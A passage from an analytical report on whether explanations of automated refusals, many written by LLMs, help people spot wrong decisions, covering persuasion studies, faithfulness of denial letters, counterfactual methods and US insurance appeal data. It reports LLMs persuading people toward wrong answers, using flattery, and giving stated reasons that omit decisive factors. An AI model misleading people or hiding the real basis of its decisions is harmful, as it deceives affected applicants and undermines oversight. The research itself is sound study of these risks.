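The top two rows don't compare LLMs and people fairly, although they seem to show that truth matters much less when an LLM is arguing. The LLM figures include many conversations about questions that the researchers chose because participants were unsure of them. On average, participants started out 65% sure of their answer in the LLM conversations and 88% sure in the human ones. The bottom two rows come from a single experiment in which starting confidence was similar. There, LLMs defending a wrong answer succeeded nearly twice as often as people did. The gap in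 success rate between right and wrong answers was also smaller for LLMs, at 15 points against 32, but chance could explain that difference.

LLMs were better than people at defending wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't settle whether being right adds less to an LLM's persuasiveness than to a person's. The human advisors were at a disadvantage because many had to defend answers they didn't understand. For example, one participant arguing for a correct answer explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

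### Ease of reading

These experiments used whole explanations, and "fluent" can refer to several features of them. A bank could make Aisha's letter easier to read by shortening its sentences, make it longer, or remove any hint of doubt. It could also give a better argument, for instance by explaining why borrowers with a high debt-to-income ratio often fall behind on payments. Each of these changes might make her more likely to accept the refusal, but in a different way.

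When people can't verify an explanation, they tend to judge it by its coherence, fluency and source rather than its accuracy, according to research summarised by de Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*. A false statement could therefore seem truer when it is easy to read. The headline study by Danry and colleagues provides little direct evidence for this. False explanations lowered belief in true headlines slightly more when they were easier to read, by about 0.2 points on the five-point truth scale for a 20-point difference on a 100-point scale of reading ease. That result was borderline, and they found no relationship for false headlines.

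The researchers looked for this correlation afterwards, in only 28 headlines with one false explanation each. The easier explanations may have differed from the harder ones in many other ways. To isolate the effect of wording, a study would have to present the same false reason in plain and in convoluted prose and assign the versions at random.

Plain writing can also help readers find a mistake. In the maze experiments from the previous section, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to understand. A bank that made its letters harder to read so that they would be less persuasive would mostly prevent people from finding errors.

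### Length and detail

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of an LLM's explanations separately from the confidence they expressed. In this part of the research, 179 people saw questions with the LLM's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The longest explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

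In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were more confident in an LLM's answers when they saw a long explanation than a short one, and more confident with a short one than with none. But they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this by how often a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

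Extra length therefore seems to work like the soothing letter A in the first section, which made applicants less willing to object but no better or worse at spotting errors. One likely reason is that participants knew too little about the subjects to check the extra sentences, and were impressed by them instead. Most also lacked the knowledge to improve on the LLM's answers. When they rejected its answer to a multiple-choice question and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions.

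In the headline study, length had the opposite effect when false explanations disputed true headlines. Each extra ten words left belief in the headline about 0.3 points higher. Danry and colleagues think a long-winded attack on a true story may help people realise that it is true. This result comes from the same unplanned analysis of a few texts as the result on reading ease. Still, extra detail about events in the news plausibly gives readers something they can recognise as false, unlike extra detail about an unfamiliar exam question.

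In a letter, the subject of the extra words matters. Aisha could check every line of a list of her debts, but not another paragraph on the bank's commitment to responsible lending.

Almost any supporting material can make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants used an LLM's explanations, passages retrieved by a search, or both to judge whether claims were true. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong, and the retrieved passages alone made them more confident than the explanations alone did. A bank that attached pages of lending policy to a refusal might have the same effect without using an LLM.

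### Expressed confidence

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants rated answers that began "I am not sure" much lower than those that began "I am somewhat sure", which they rated lower than those that began "I am sure". Some of the less confident answers also contained reasons for doubt, so the opening words may not explain the whole difference.

This sensitivity can be useful if the wording reflects the LLM's confidence. An LLM assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and these track its accuracy fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their data using only the cases where the wording matched these probabilities, so that "I am not sure" accompanied answers with a low probability. Participants in these cases were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the LLM's ordinary explanations. They still didn't answer more questions correctly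 themselves, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one. But a refused applicant needs only a reason to look further.

An LLM's stated confidence also seems to make readers more confident. In an experiment with 1,364 people, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants became surer of their own answers after seeing an LLM's answer, most noticeably when they also saw its stated confidence.

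Expressions of doubt don't always make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had a smaller effect. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an LLM that was right about four of them. Some participants saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step in the reasoning, and some the uncertain words shaded red.

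Shading uncertain words red made people agree with the LLM more often than showing no sign of uncertainty, perhaps because the unshaded words looked certain by comparison. The other two ways of showing uncertainty didn't change how often people agreed, but made them less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step were also less likely to search the web or open the links provided. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

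A bank could have its LLM say how sure it is. That might help some applicants, such as one whose predicted risk of default fell just above the bank's threshold, but it wouldn't help Aisha. Her recorded ratio is 47% and the limit is 43%, so the rule gives a clear answer, and the LLM would be justified in expressing certainty about it. The doubt is about the debts on file, which the software uses to calculate the ratio without checking them. To warn her honestly, the bank would have to write that it had not checked whether its record of her debts was current.

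### The quality of the argument

Some of GPT-3's false explanations only appeared to support their conclusion. For a fake headline announcing that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize, the explanation mentioned honours for his research on H.I.V., which wouldn't show that he had won that prize. Danry and colleagues called such explanations logically invalid. They found that people believed false headlines less after reading one, by about 0.35 points. For true headlines labelled false, logical flaws made no significant difference.

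Danry and colleagues also had a newer LLM, GPT-4, estimate how true the public would find each statement in the false explanations and how well they would think it supported the conclusion. Explanations that scored higher for apparent support changed beliefs more, while the apparent truth of the statements had no significant effect. This is only suggestive because the scores came from an LLM rather than from readers, but it fits the result for logical flaws.

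Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise bad logic would make them more resistant. That might help with fake news, but Aisha's letter has no logical flaw for her to notice. If her debts really took up 47% of her income, a refusal under a 43% limit would follow. The argument is valid but one of its premises is false, and she can't find out which one by checking the logic.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports another experiment, with more than 200 participants. People reported almost as much trust in persuasive explanations of wrong outputs as in ordinary explanations of right ones. Trust in wrong outputs held up best when the explanation resembled expert communication, with a neutral tone, authoritative evidence and reasoning suited to the field. Competent refusal letters share these features. In the study by Marusich and colleagues described in the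 previous section, neutral explanations increased reliance on an AI, while propaganda didn't clearly do so. A sober letter would therefore probably discourage challenges more than a florid one.

Among these features, the evidence is strongest for length and expressed confidence, because Steyvers and colleagues varied them deliberately. It is weaker for argument quality, and much weaker for the claim that smooth prose by itself makes people accept wrong decisions.

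### When the claim is about the reader

Little was at stake in the canoe question. People care more about politics, and Jones and colleagues cite research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which LLMs influenced political opinions as effectively as expert consultants and debaters did. They also cite a study by Phuong and colleagues in which LLMs influenced people's donations to charity. The donation result is important because giving money is an action, whereas most research on explanations measures only ratings. Persuading someone not to appeal should also be easier than persuading them to give money.

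The size of the effect varies widely. Jones and colleagues report that typical studies of LLM persuasion find shifts of around 5 to 15 percentage points, whereas their own LLMs shifted people's confidence by as much as 48 points. They suggest that people may defer more readily to an LLM on questions of fact and reasoning, and may be less emotionally invested in those questions than in political ones.

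A refusal resembles both cases. Whether Aisha's debts exceed the bank's limit is a question of fact, so she may be ready to defer, but she cares a great deal about the answer. She can also check it against her own records, which people discussing physics or politics with an LLM usually can't do, so we can't apply any of these figures to refusals.

De Jong and colleagues tested beliefs closer to people's own circumstances. They asked 236 people who did paid tasks online whether they agreed with five common misconceptions about gig work, such as that gig workers generally have protections like a minimum wage and workers' compensation. All but nine believed at least one. Those who did then saw a counterargument written by experts, by an LLM, or by combining the two. Their agreement with the misconceptions fell whichever kind they saw.

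In this case, persuasion helped people see a problem with their own working conditions, the step Felstiner and colleagues call naming. Persuasion could therefore encourage complaints as well as discourage them. However, the statements concerned gig work in general, not whether a platform had underpaid a particular participant. Participants also gave their second rating just after reading the rebuttal, when some may have felt they were expected to change their minds.

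People who know their own affairs should be somewhat harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues found that, among participants who were only 50% sure of their answer, an LLM advisor was about 1 percentage point more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for a wrong one. Among those who were 90% sure, the difference was about 17 points, and most of it came from participants who were confident and right. An LLM could talk an estimated 82% of participants out of a right answer if they were 50% sure of it, and 60% if they were 90% sure.

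Aisha is almost certain that she has paid off her car, and she has better reasons for her confidence than the participants, who were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. But the bank's letter doesn't mention the car. It makes a claim about her debt-to-income ratio, which she may never have worked out. On that question she is more like someone who is 50% sure, so a false claim may convince her as easily as a true one. If the letter listed her debts, it would contradict something she knows, and she would resist it much more even if the wording were just as fluent.

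### A letter and a chatbot

A letter can't respond when Aisha thinks of an objection, and she can set it aside, show it to a friend or reread it beside her loan papers. A bank could replace or supplement the letter with a chatbot that discusses the refusal and answers each objection before she reaches the appeal form.

Jones and colleagues compared conversations with an LLM to a one-line hint that gave only the answer. In the last round of their third experiment, 42% of participants who were right and confident abandoned their answer after a conversation, against 17% after the hint. The next table shows how often participants who received no feedback changed their answers in the earlier rounds, which included both right and wrong advice.

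| | Gave up a wrong answer after right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

People who got the hint couldn't tell good advice from bad. Conversation made people much better at this, perhaps because false positions are harder to defend under questioning. Their d′, the measure of this ability in signal detection theory, rose from about -0.2 to 0.9. But conversation also made them so much more willing to give way that fewer kept a right answer (52% compared with 68%). If applicants behaved similarly, a chatbot could improve their judgement and still suppress legitimate challenges.

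The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and a hint without reasons is a poor substitute for a letter. A better test would give one group a written explanation and let another group discuss the same explanation with an LLM. Conversation length may not matter much, since Jones and colleagues found little relation between the number of messages and the advisor's success.

Flattery may matter more. When an LLM complimented the participant in its first message, the odds of success were about two and a half times as high, even after the researchers accounted for features of the participant's opening message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. They hadn't assigned the compliments at random, so some other difference between the conversations could be responsible. They saw much less flattery from GPT-5 in the fourth experiment than from GPT-4.5 in earlier ones.

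A chatbot can also concede that it is wrong, which a letter can't do. The researchers instructed the LLMs never to change sides, but they conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer. Nearly half of all the concessions concerned one puzzle, in which a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The LLM had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, though the correct answer is day 9. The arithmetic is so simple that the LLM conceded in 54% of those conversations. GPT-5 didn't concede once in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had by then removed that puzzle and partly, they think, because it follows instructions more strictly.

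What a bank's chatbot does for Aisha therefore depends on its instructions and on what it can see. Suppose she asks which debts the bank counted. A chatbot with access to her file could list them, and she would find the car loan within a minute. If it also had permission to report errors, it could send the case to a reviewer. A chatbot that had only the ratio and the limit couldn't answer her question. It could still explain why lenders use such ratios, sympathise with her and suggest ways to reduce her spending, which might mislead her even if nobody at the bank intended that.

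We can't tell from the experiments how many applicants would drop a justified appeal. Jones and colleagues measured people's answers right after the conversation and didn't pay them for correct answers. Someone who leaves a chat half persuaded may think of a new objection the next morning, and losing a mortgage gives her good reason to keep thinking.

But even a modest effect could undo the benefit of a good letter. In the first section's invented figures, 800 of the 2,000 wrongly refused applicants appealed when given explanation B, which listed each applicant's debts, compared with 600 when given no explanation. If the lender put a chatbot in front of the appeal form and it dissuaded a quarter of those 800, the number would fall back to 600. The appeals office would have no record of the other 200 unless the lender kept the conversations and someone compared them with the files.

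## Do AI-written explanations of denials help people find the error?

A letter can mislead an applicant even if every fact in it is true. Suppose a lender approves applications that score at least 600 points. Its software misreads a record in Ruth's file as showing missed payments and takes off 90 points. She also loses 25 points because she opened her first account only two years ago. She scores 540, and the lender's LLM writes her a letter saying the lender can't offer her a loan because her credit history is too short.

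Ruth does have a short credit history, so she believes the letter, accepts the refusal and never learns about the arrears entry. But a longer history would have raised her score only to 565 points, which is still a refusal. Without the arrears entry, she would have scored 630 and got the loan.

The letter is therefore not faithful, because it doesn't name the factor that produced the refusal. Someone who compared it with Ruth's file would find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, they would have to compare it with how the system scored her.

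A lender could end up sending such a letter in several ways. An LLM that is not given the reasons for a refusal may produce a common one. A lender could also choose the reason least likely to be questioned, such as the age of the applicant's first account, which few people can dispute. If an LLM makes the decision, its stated reasoning may leave out factors that affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested LLMs on hiring, loan and university admission decisions for factors that changed the decisions but went largely unmentioned, and reports statistically significant ones in hiring.

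Some groups may get worse explanations than others. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, five LLMs explained 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, work and education. Certain values in the data led them to make plausible but false statements, which were more common for some social groups because those groups had these values more often. Using a more faithful LLM removed this difference. Giving LLMs a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, also led them to explain less to some groups or describe them more negatively.

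### One refusal, two reasons

A refusal is overdetermined if it has more than one reason and each would have been enough on its own. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000 a year or whose debts exceed 40% of what they own. Daniel's file shows an income of $27,000 and debts equal to 46% of what he owns. The lender's letter mentions only his debts. It is accurate, since 46% is enough for a refusal. But if Daniel gets his debts down to 35% and applies again, the lender will refuse him because of his income.

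Whether this letter is faithful depends on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes a sufficiency test, which keeps only the cited factors and checks whether they still support the decision, and a comprehensiveness test, which removes them and checks whether support falls. Daniel's letter passes the sufficiency test, because his debts alone would lead to a refusal, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the lender would refuse him without them too. The paper shows that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argues that the choice of test should be justified by the setting. Comprehensiveness is more useful for someone looking for an error, because it shows whether the decision would change if the stated reason didn't apply.

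Suppose both entries in Daniel's file are wrong. His recorded income leaves out a second job that pays $4,000 a year, and his debt ratio includes a loan he has repaid. Without that loan, the ratio would be 30%. With the correct figures, his application should be approved. The letter leads him to check his debts, and he proves that he has repaid the loan. The lender corrects the ratio and runs the application again, but refuses him because the file still shows an income of $27,000. The lender's records now include a failed appeal, even though the decision was wrong.

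Daniel could challenge the income entry next, but some people give up at each round. If 40% of applicants in his position challenge each letter, only 16% will get both entries corrected. But if he really did earn $27,000, the refusal would be right despite the mistake about his debts. An applicant who knows only one of the reasons can't tell whether a challenge is worth making.

### Testing LLMs on overdetermined refusals

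*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured how often LLM explanations fail in this way. In one test case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact disqualifies the family. The LLM Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family acted on this explanation and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

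The study's main measure is recourse validity. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval, while the person still asks for the same thing. Proposition 1 in the paper gives the exact condition. Call a set of facts a reason if it is enough to force the refusal and no smaller part of it is. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the reasons, and let Δ be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out of both any facts that define the request itself. Provided the request alone doesn't force a refusal,

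RV = 1 if and only if Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

The cited facts must include at least one fact from every reason. If they include none of the facts in some reason, changing them can't reverse the refusal, because that reason still holds. Daniel's reasons are {income} and {debt ratio}, so a letter that cites only the debt ratio misses {income}. When the cited facts include at least one from every reason, the remaining facts don't contain a complete reason and can't guarantee a refusal, so some values of the cited facts lead to approval. Citing just one reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others.

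Arunkumar V applied this to seven rule systems. Three cover US benefits (food assistance, public housing and federal student aid), and four control access to computer systems, such as who may edit a document. In six of the seven, at least 95% of the refusals with two or more reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. The exception was a policy for sharing code in which the reasons all involve the user's role. These figures weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how common the problem is among real applicants.

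Twenty LLMs then explained refusals from these systems: eleven small open-weight models, four larger open models, and five frontier models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They were given the rules, the request and the decision. Under the standard prompt, they had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Across all the prompts, the study scored 141,750 explanations, using an LLM to pick out the facts each one cited. A human check of 200 explanations gave the same verdict on recourse 95% of the time.

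When a refusal had several reasons, the small models given the standard prompt wrote recourse-valid explanations 23% to 70% of the time, compared with 44% to 97% for the larger open models and 92% to 99% for the frontier models. The next table shows the averages by number of reasons.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Four open models that reasoned before answering | Frontier models |
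|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The best current LLMs avoid most of the problem, but this may depend on giving them the rules. Gemma-4-31B, a larger open model, scored 97% with the rules and 58% without them. On public housing, its score fell from 100% to 15%. The study tested no other model of that size or larger without the rules, but a bank could have the same problem if its LLM receives only the outcome and a few inputs.

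Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't reliably show whether acting on them would get the person approved. Among explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would still have left the person refused. Arunkumar V also measured how often a check would rate an explanation that would work if followed above one that wouldn't, where guessing would give 50%. For refusals with several reasons, checking whether the explanation gave a reason that the rules had triggered scored 49%. Three LLM judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct, scoring 56% to 62%, and they gave most explanations high marks. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge scored 97% and the worst 67%. A lender that checks its letters only for accuracy would probably find nothing wrong with the ones to Ruth and Daniel.

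Adding a sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. It also made the small models' explanations longer, and most of them cited more facts unrelated to the refusal. Giving three small models a complete list of the reasons, computed from the rules, raised their average score to 95%.

The refusals in the study were all correct under the rules, so it measured recourse, not challenges to wrong decisions. But challenges have the same limit, because correcting an entry can't reverse a refusal if another reason for it still stands. Which reason the LLMs give may also matter. In a separate test on an invented rule system, five open models that named only one reason tended to pick the same one, and they tended to choose striking reasons over simple ones. If LLMs do this in refusal letters, many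 people's letters could leave out a mistaken entry because it is dull.

### What counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can reveal

A lender can also base its letters on a method that analyses the model from outside. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined three common methods of this kind and found them poorly suited to challenging decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different version of the applicant who would have got the opposite decision. LIME runs the model on many invented cases similar to the applicant's, then fits a simple formula to the results to give each input a weight and a direction. Anchors looks for conditions, such as a long loan combined with a low bank balance, under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar cases.

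An applicant can compare these explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German loan data. It rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight, which means that asking for more improved the applicant's chances. This makes recourse easy, because the applicant need only ask for another 38 marks.

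This is much less useful for challenging a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a conflict between an explanation and a correct common-sense rule shows that the model errs somewhere close to the applicant's case, but not that the decision about the applicant was wrong. Here, the model may have been right to refuse 1,344 marks and wrong to accept 1,382.

| Method | Common-sense rule it can contradict | What the conflict establishes |
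|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | A wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar |
| LIME | Earning more shouldn't hurt, if all else is equal | An inaccurate estimate for the applicant or someone similar, perhaps with no wrong decision |
| Anchors | Certain facts should be enough for approval | A wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar |

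Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a lender could admit that an explanation is odd and still stand by its refusal. Common sense can also be wrong, since a very high income, for example, may come from unstable self-employment. Still, an odd explanation may be enough to get a case reviewed, which takes less evidence than reversing the decision.

### Mistakes in the data

All three methods start from the applicant's recorded details and show how the model responds when those details change. They can't detect that one of the details is false. In Huang and Grote's example of Aisha's mortgage, if the bank told her that she would have been approved with a ratio below 43%, she could work out that hers is 38% and realise that something had gone wrong. But nothing ensures that she gets this counterfactual.

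Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, which Huang and Grote call the Rashomon problem. Ruth was 60 points short, and a bigger deposit might have made up the difference. A letter with only that explanation would be true but leave out the arrears. Huang and Grote warn that a decision maker could pick whichever counterfactual suits it, a practice Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

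Methods that rank inputs by influence would do better for Ruth. The arrears entry lowered her score more than her short history did, so SHAP would probably rank it higher. A letter reproduced in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* also gives the applicant's recorded values for the most influential inputs, such as a repayment period of 48 months, so the applicant could check them. But some errors make an unusual value look average. If a lender records a high earner's income as average, income will have a SHAP value close to zero, and the letter will probably not mention it, even if the true figure would reverse the decision.

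A prediction can also be wrong because the model lacks a relevant fact. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man, Yaojun, because he is vegan and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the general pattern doesn't apply to him. Learning that the prediction depends on his diet gives him grounds to challenge it, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why that matters.

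### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argue that counterfactuals help people contest decisions. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved her at £45,000. She now knows which of her data mattered. Without that, they point out, she might have to check tens of thousands of items to find a mistake. If she actually earns £46,000, she will spot the error at once, without needing to understand how the model works.

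This argument is convincing when the counterfactual includes the mistaken entry and its recorded value. Counterfactuals also work well when more than one factor was enough to cause the denial. Changing Daniel's debts alone wouldn't get him a loan, so a true counterfactual has to mention his income as well. It is harder to choose which true counterfactuals to give. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied ones, which makes it more likely that one will include the error. They accept that counterfactuals don't suit every purpose and can't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias.

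The counterfactual also has to be true, and a small LLM may not produce a true one by itself. When Arunkumar V asked three small models to tell people exactly what would need to change, making the proposed changes led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases, about the same as without that instruction. A lender would do better to compute the counterfactual from its decision system and have the LLM put it into words.

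### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people evidence that bears on their own case. One kind comes from training many models by the same procedure and comparing their decisions. If 30 out of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse, a model picked at random has at least a roughly 30% chance of getting the case wrong, whichever decision is right. This makes it hard for the lender to insist that the refusal was correct, though it doesn't prove that it was a mistake. The argument assumes that the applicant's data are correct, so it wouldn't help Aisha, because every model would use the same incorrect ratio of 47%.

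Seeing the data the bank used and being allowed to try other values would help Aisha. She could enter 38%, find that the system approves her, and send proof that she has paid off the car. The bank could then defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to submit facts that the system didn't use. For example, a student accused of cheating could submit earlier drafts of an essay.

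Huang and Grote suggest a simpler remedy for bad data, which is to ask applicants whether their records are correct and up to date. For other errors, they suggest letting people put a limited number of questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Without a limit, someone could reconstruct the model or learn private information about other people. Case workers would also cost money. Both papers argue for their proposals on principle, without testing them with applicants, so we don't know how many people would find an error this way.

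### When advice takes the place of a challenge

Ruth's letter might well end with advice to build up her credit history. Following it could take years, and if the arrears entry is still on file, she will have only 565 points at the end. By then it may be too late to complain. The advice also gives her something sensible to do, so she is less likely to ask whether the refusal was right.

It is not known how often this happens to real applicants. Arunkumar V had six LLMs play people who had been refused for several reasons and choose which facts to change. When the explanation gave only one reason, 73% of their answers changed nothing unrelated to that reason, and at most 4% dealt with every reason. When the explanation gave all the reasons, between 11% and 96% of answers dealt with every one, depending on the LLM. Arunkumar V stresses that this is not evidence about human readers. People know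 things about their lives that the LLMs couldn't, but a letter that gives one reason gives them little cause to look beyond it.

Advice may still be the most useful part of the letter for someone the lender rightly refused. Wachter and colleagues add that challenging a decision can cost too much or be too unlikely to succeed, so a person may prefer to change her circumstances and apply again. If the advice fails, it can expose a mistake, since a second refusal for a new reason might prompt Daniel to ask for his whole file. A mistake is more likely to stay hidden when the advice works, because if Aisha cuts her spending and gets her mortgage at the next attempt, she will have no reason to look at the bank's records.

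## How many health insurance denials go unchallenged, and why?

US regulators make some health insurers disclose how often they deny requests and how often they reverse a denial on appeal. The figures have gaps, but they make health insurance one of the better places to look for wrong decisions that nobody challenges. An insurer can refuse a doctor's request to approve treatment in advance (a prior authorization denial) or refuse to pay the bill afterwards (a claim denial).

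In surveys, people report appealing fairly often. For the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, the polling firm SSRS interviewed 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance between July and October 2025. Of these, 21% said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a relative. About half of them appealed. Of those who appealed a prior authorization denial, 30% got the recommended care, 25% got approval for a different kind of care, and a third lost. Of those who appealed a claim denial, a third got the bill reduced or cancelled.

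The appeal rate is far lower in insurers' own records. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered.

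The appeal rate is higher for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half the people on Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

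In March 2026, many more insurers had to publish prior authorization figures for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analysed the data from 14 large insurers. In 2025 they denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage and reversed 67% of appealed denials. The figures were 14% and 47% in privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, and 18% and 43% in ACA marketplace plans. Bloomberg's reporters examined the same kind of data from Aetna, Centene, Elevance, Humana and UnitedHealth. They found that patients who appealed won about half the time, and nine times out of ten in some plans, according to Potter's *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (2026).

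But insurers only have to publish percentages. An insurer that reports reversing 67% of appealed denials doesn't have to disclose whether it received 300 appeals or 30,000, so the new data don't show how many denials went unchallenged.

### One in two or one in 300?

The survey and the HealthCare.gov records differ so much partly because the Commonwealth Fund counted people and KFF counted claims. One illness can produce many claims, and patients may never hear about some of the denials. Of the reasons insurers gave for denials on HealthCare.gov, a quarter were administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim, 36% were "other", and only 5% concerned medical necessity. If a clinic files a new claim after a denial, the first claim still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the second.

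The two sources also count different things as appeals. Insurers report formal appeals, while people answering a survey may include a phone call or a second request from their doctor. One man in a Commonwealth Fund focus group planned to appeal a refusal of physical therapy by asking his therapist to reword the request and send it again. His insurer might record that as a new request. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who reported a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

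Both rates could be correct. In an invented example, 100 families each have 31 denials, one that the family notices and 30 that a clinic's billing office sorts out. Fifty families object to the denial they noticed, 40 by phone or through a doctor and ten with a formal appeal. A survey would find that half the families appealed, while the insurer would record ten appeals against 3,100 denials, or 0.3%.

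The survey has weaknesses too. People who spent weeks fighting a denial probably remember it better than people who paid without objecting, so the survey may overstate how often people object. It also included people with employer insurance, whom the HealthCare.gov data leave out. Still, it is the better guide to how often people object to a denial they know about, and the lower HealthCare.gov figure shouldn't be read as the share of patients who object when they are denied.

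### What a reversal rate leaves out

The Bloomberg figures cover only the denials that someone appealed, so Potter's conclusion that at least half of all denials involve medically necessary care doesn't follow from them.

Imagine that patients appeal ten out of 100 denials and the insurer reverses eight. If the reviews were accurate, eight of the ten were wrong and two were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 90. If they were all right, eight of the 100 denials were wrong, and if they were all wrong, 98 were. More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and the insurer reverses a share *r* of those, then

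*ar* ≤ share of denials that are wrong ≤ 1 − *a*(1 − *r*)

The two limits differ by 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate raises both limits, but only more appeals can narrow the range.

The next table applies this to real figures. The last three rows cover care after a hospital stay. Their figures come from reviews by HHS OIG, the US health department's watchdog, including *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), and from a summary in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

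| Type of denial | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Share wrong, lowest possible | Share wrong, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
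| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Insurers reversed appealed denials of nursing care far more often than those of long-term hospital care. But both kinds of denial could have had the same error rate, anywhere from 17% to 77%.

The share of all denials that are wrong is probably well below the share of appealed denials that are reversed, because patients and doctors have some idea which denials are wrong and appeal those more often. Some reversals have little to do with error. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to grant them. Other reversals happen because someone supplies a missing document. An executive at Duly Health and Care, an Illinois medical group, told Bloomberg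 that about 60% of the appeals it won involved such administrative problems. Under the first section's definition, such a denial is still wrong if a full review would have turned up the document, even if the insurer's reviewer judged the available papers correctly.

Insurers may also uphold wrong denials. In New York, patients who lose an appeal to their insurer can ask outside experts to review the denial. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* reports that these experts overturned the denial in 46.7% of 51,394 cases closed between 2019 and 2025. Those cases are also a selected group, but they show that losing an appeal to the insurer is weak evidence that the denial was right. If some upheld denials were wrong, the upper limits in the table should be higher still.

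### A sample that included unchallenged denials

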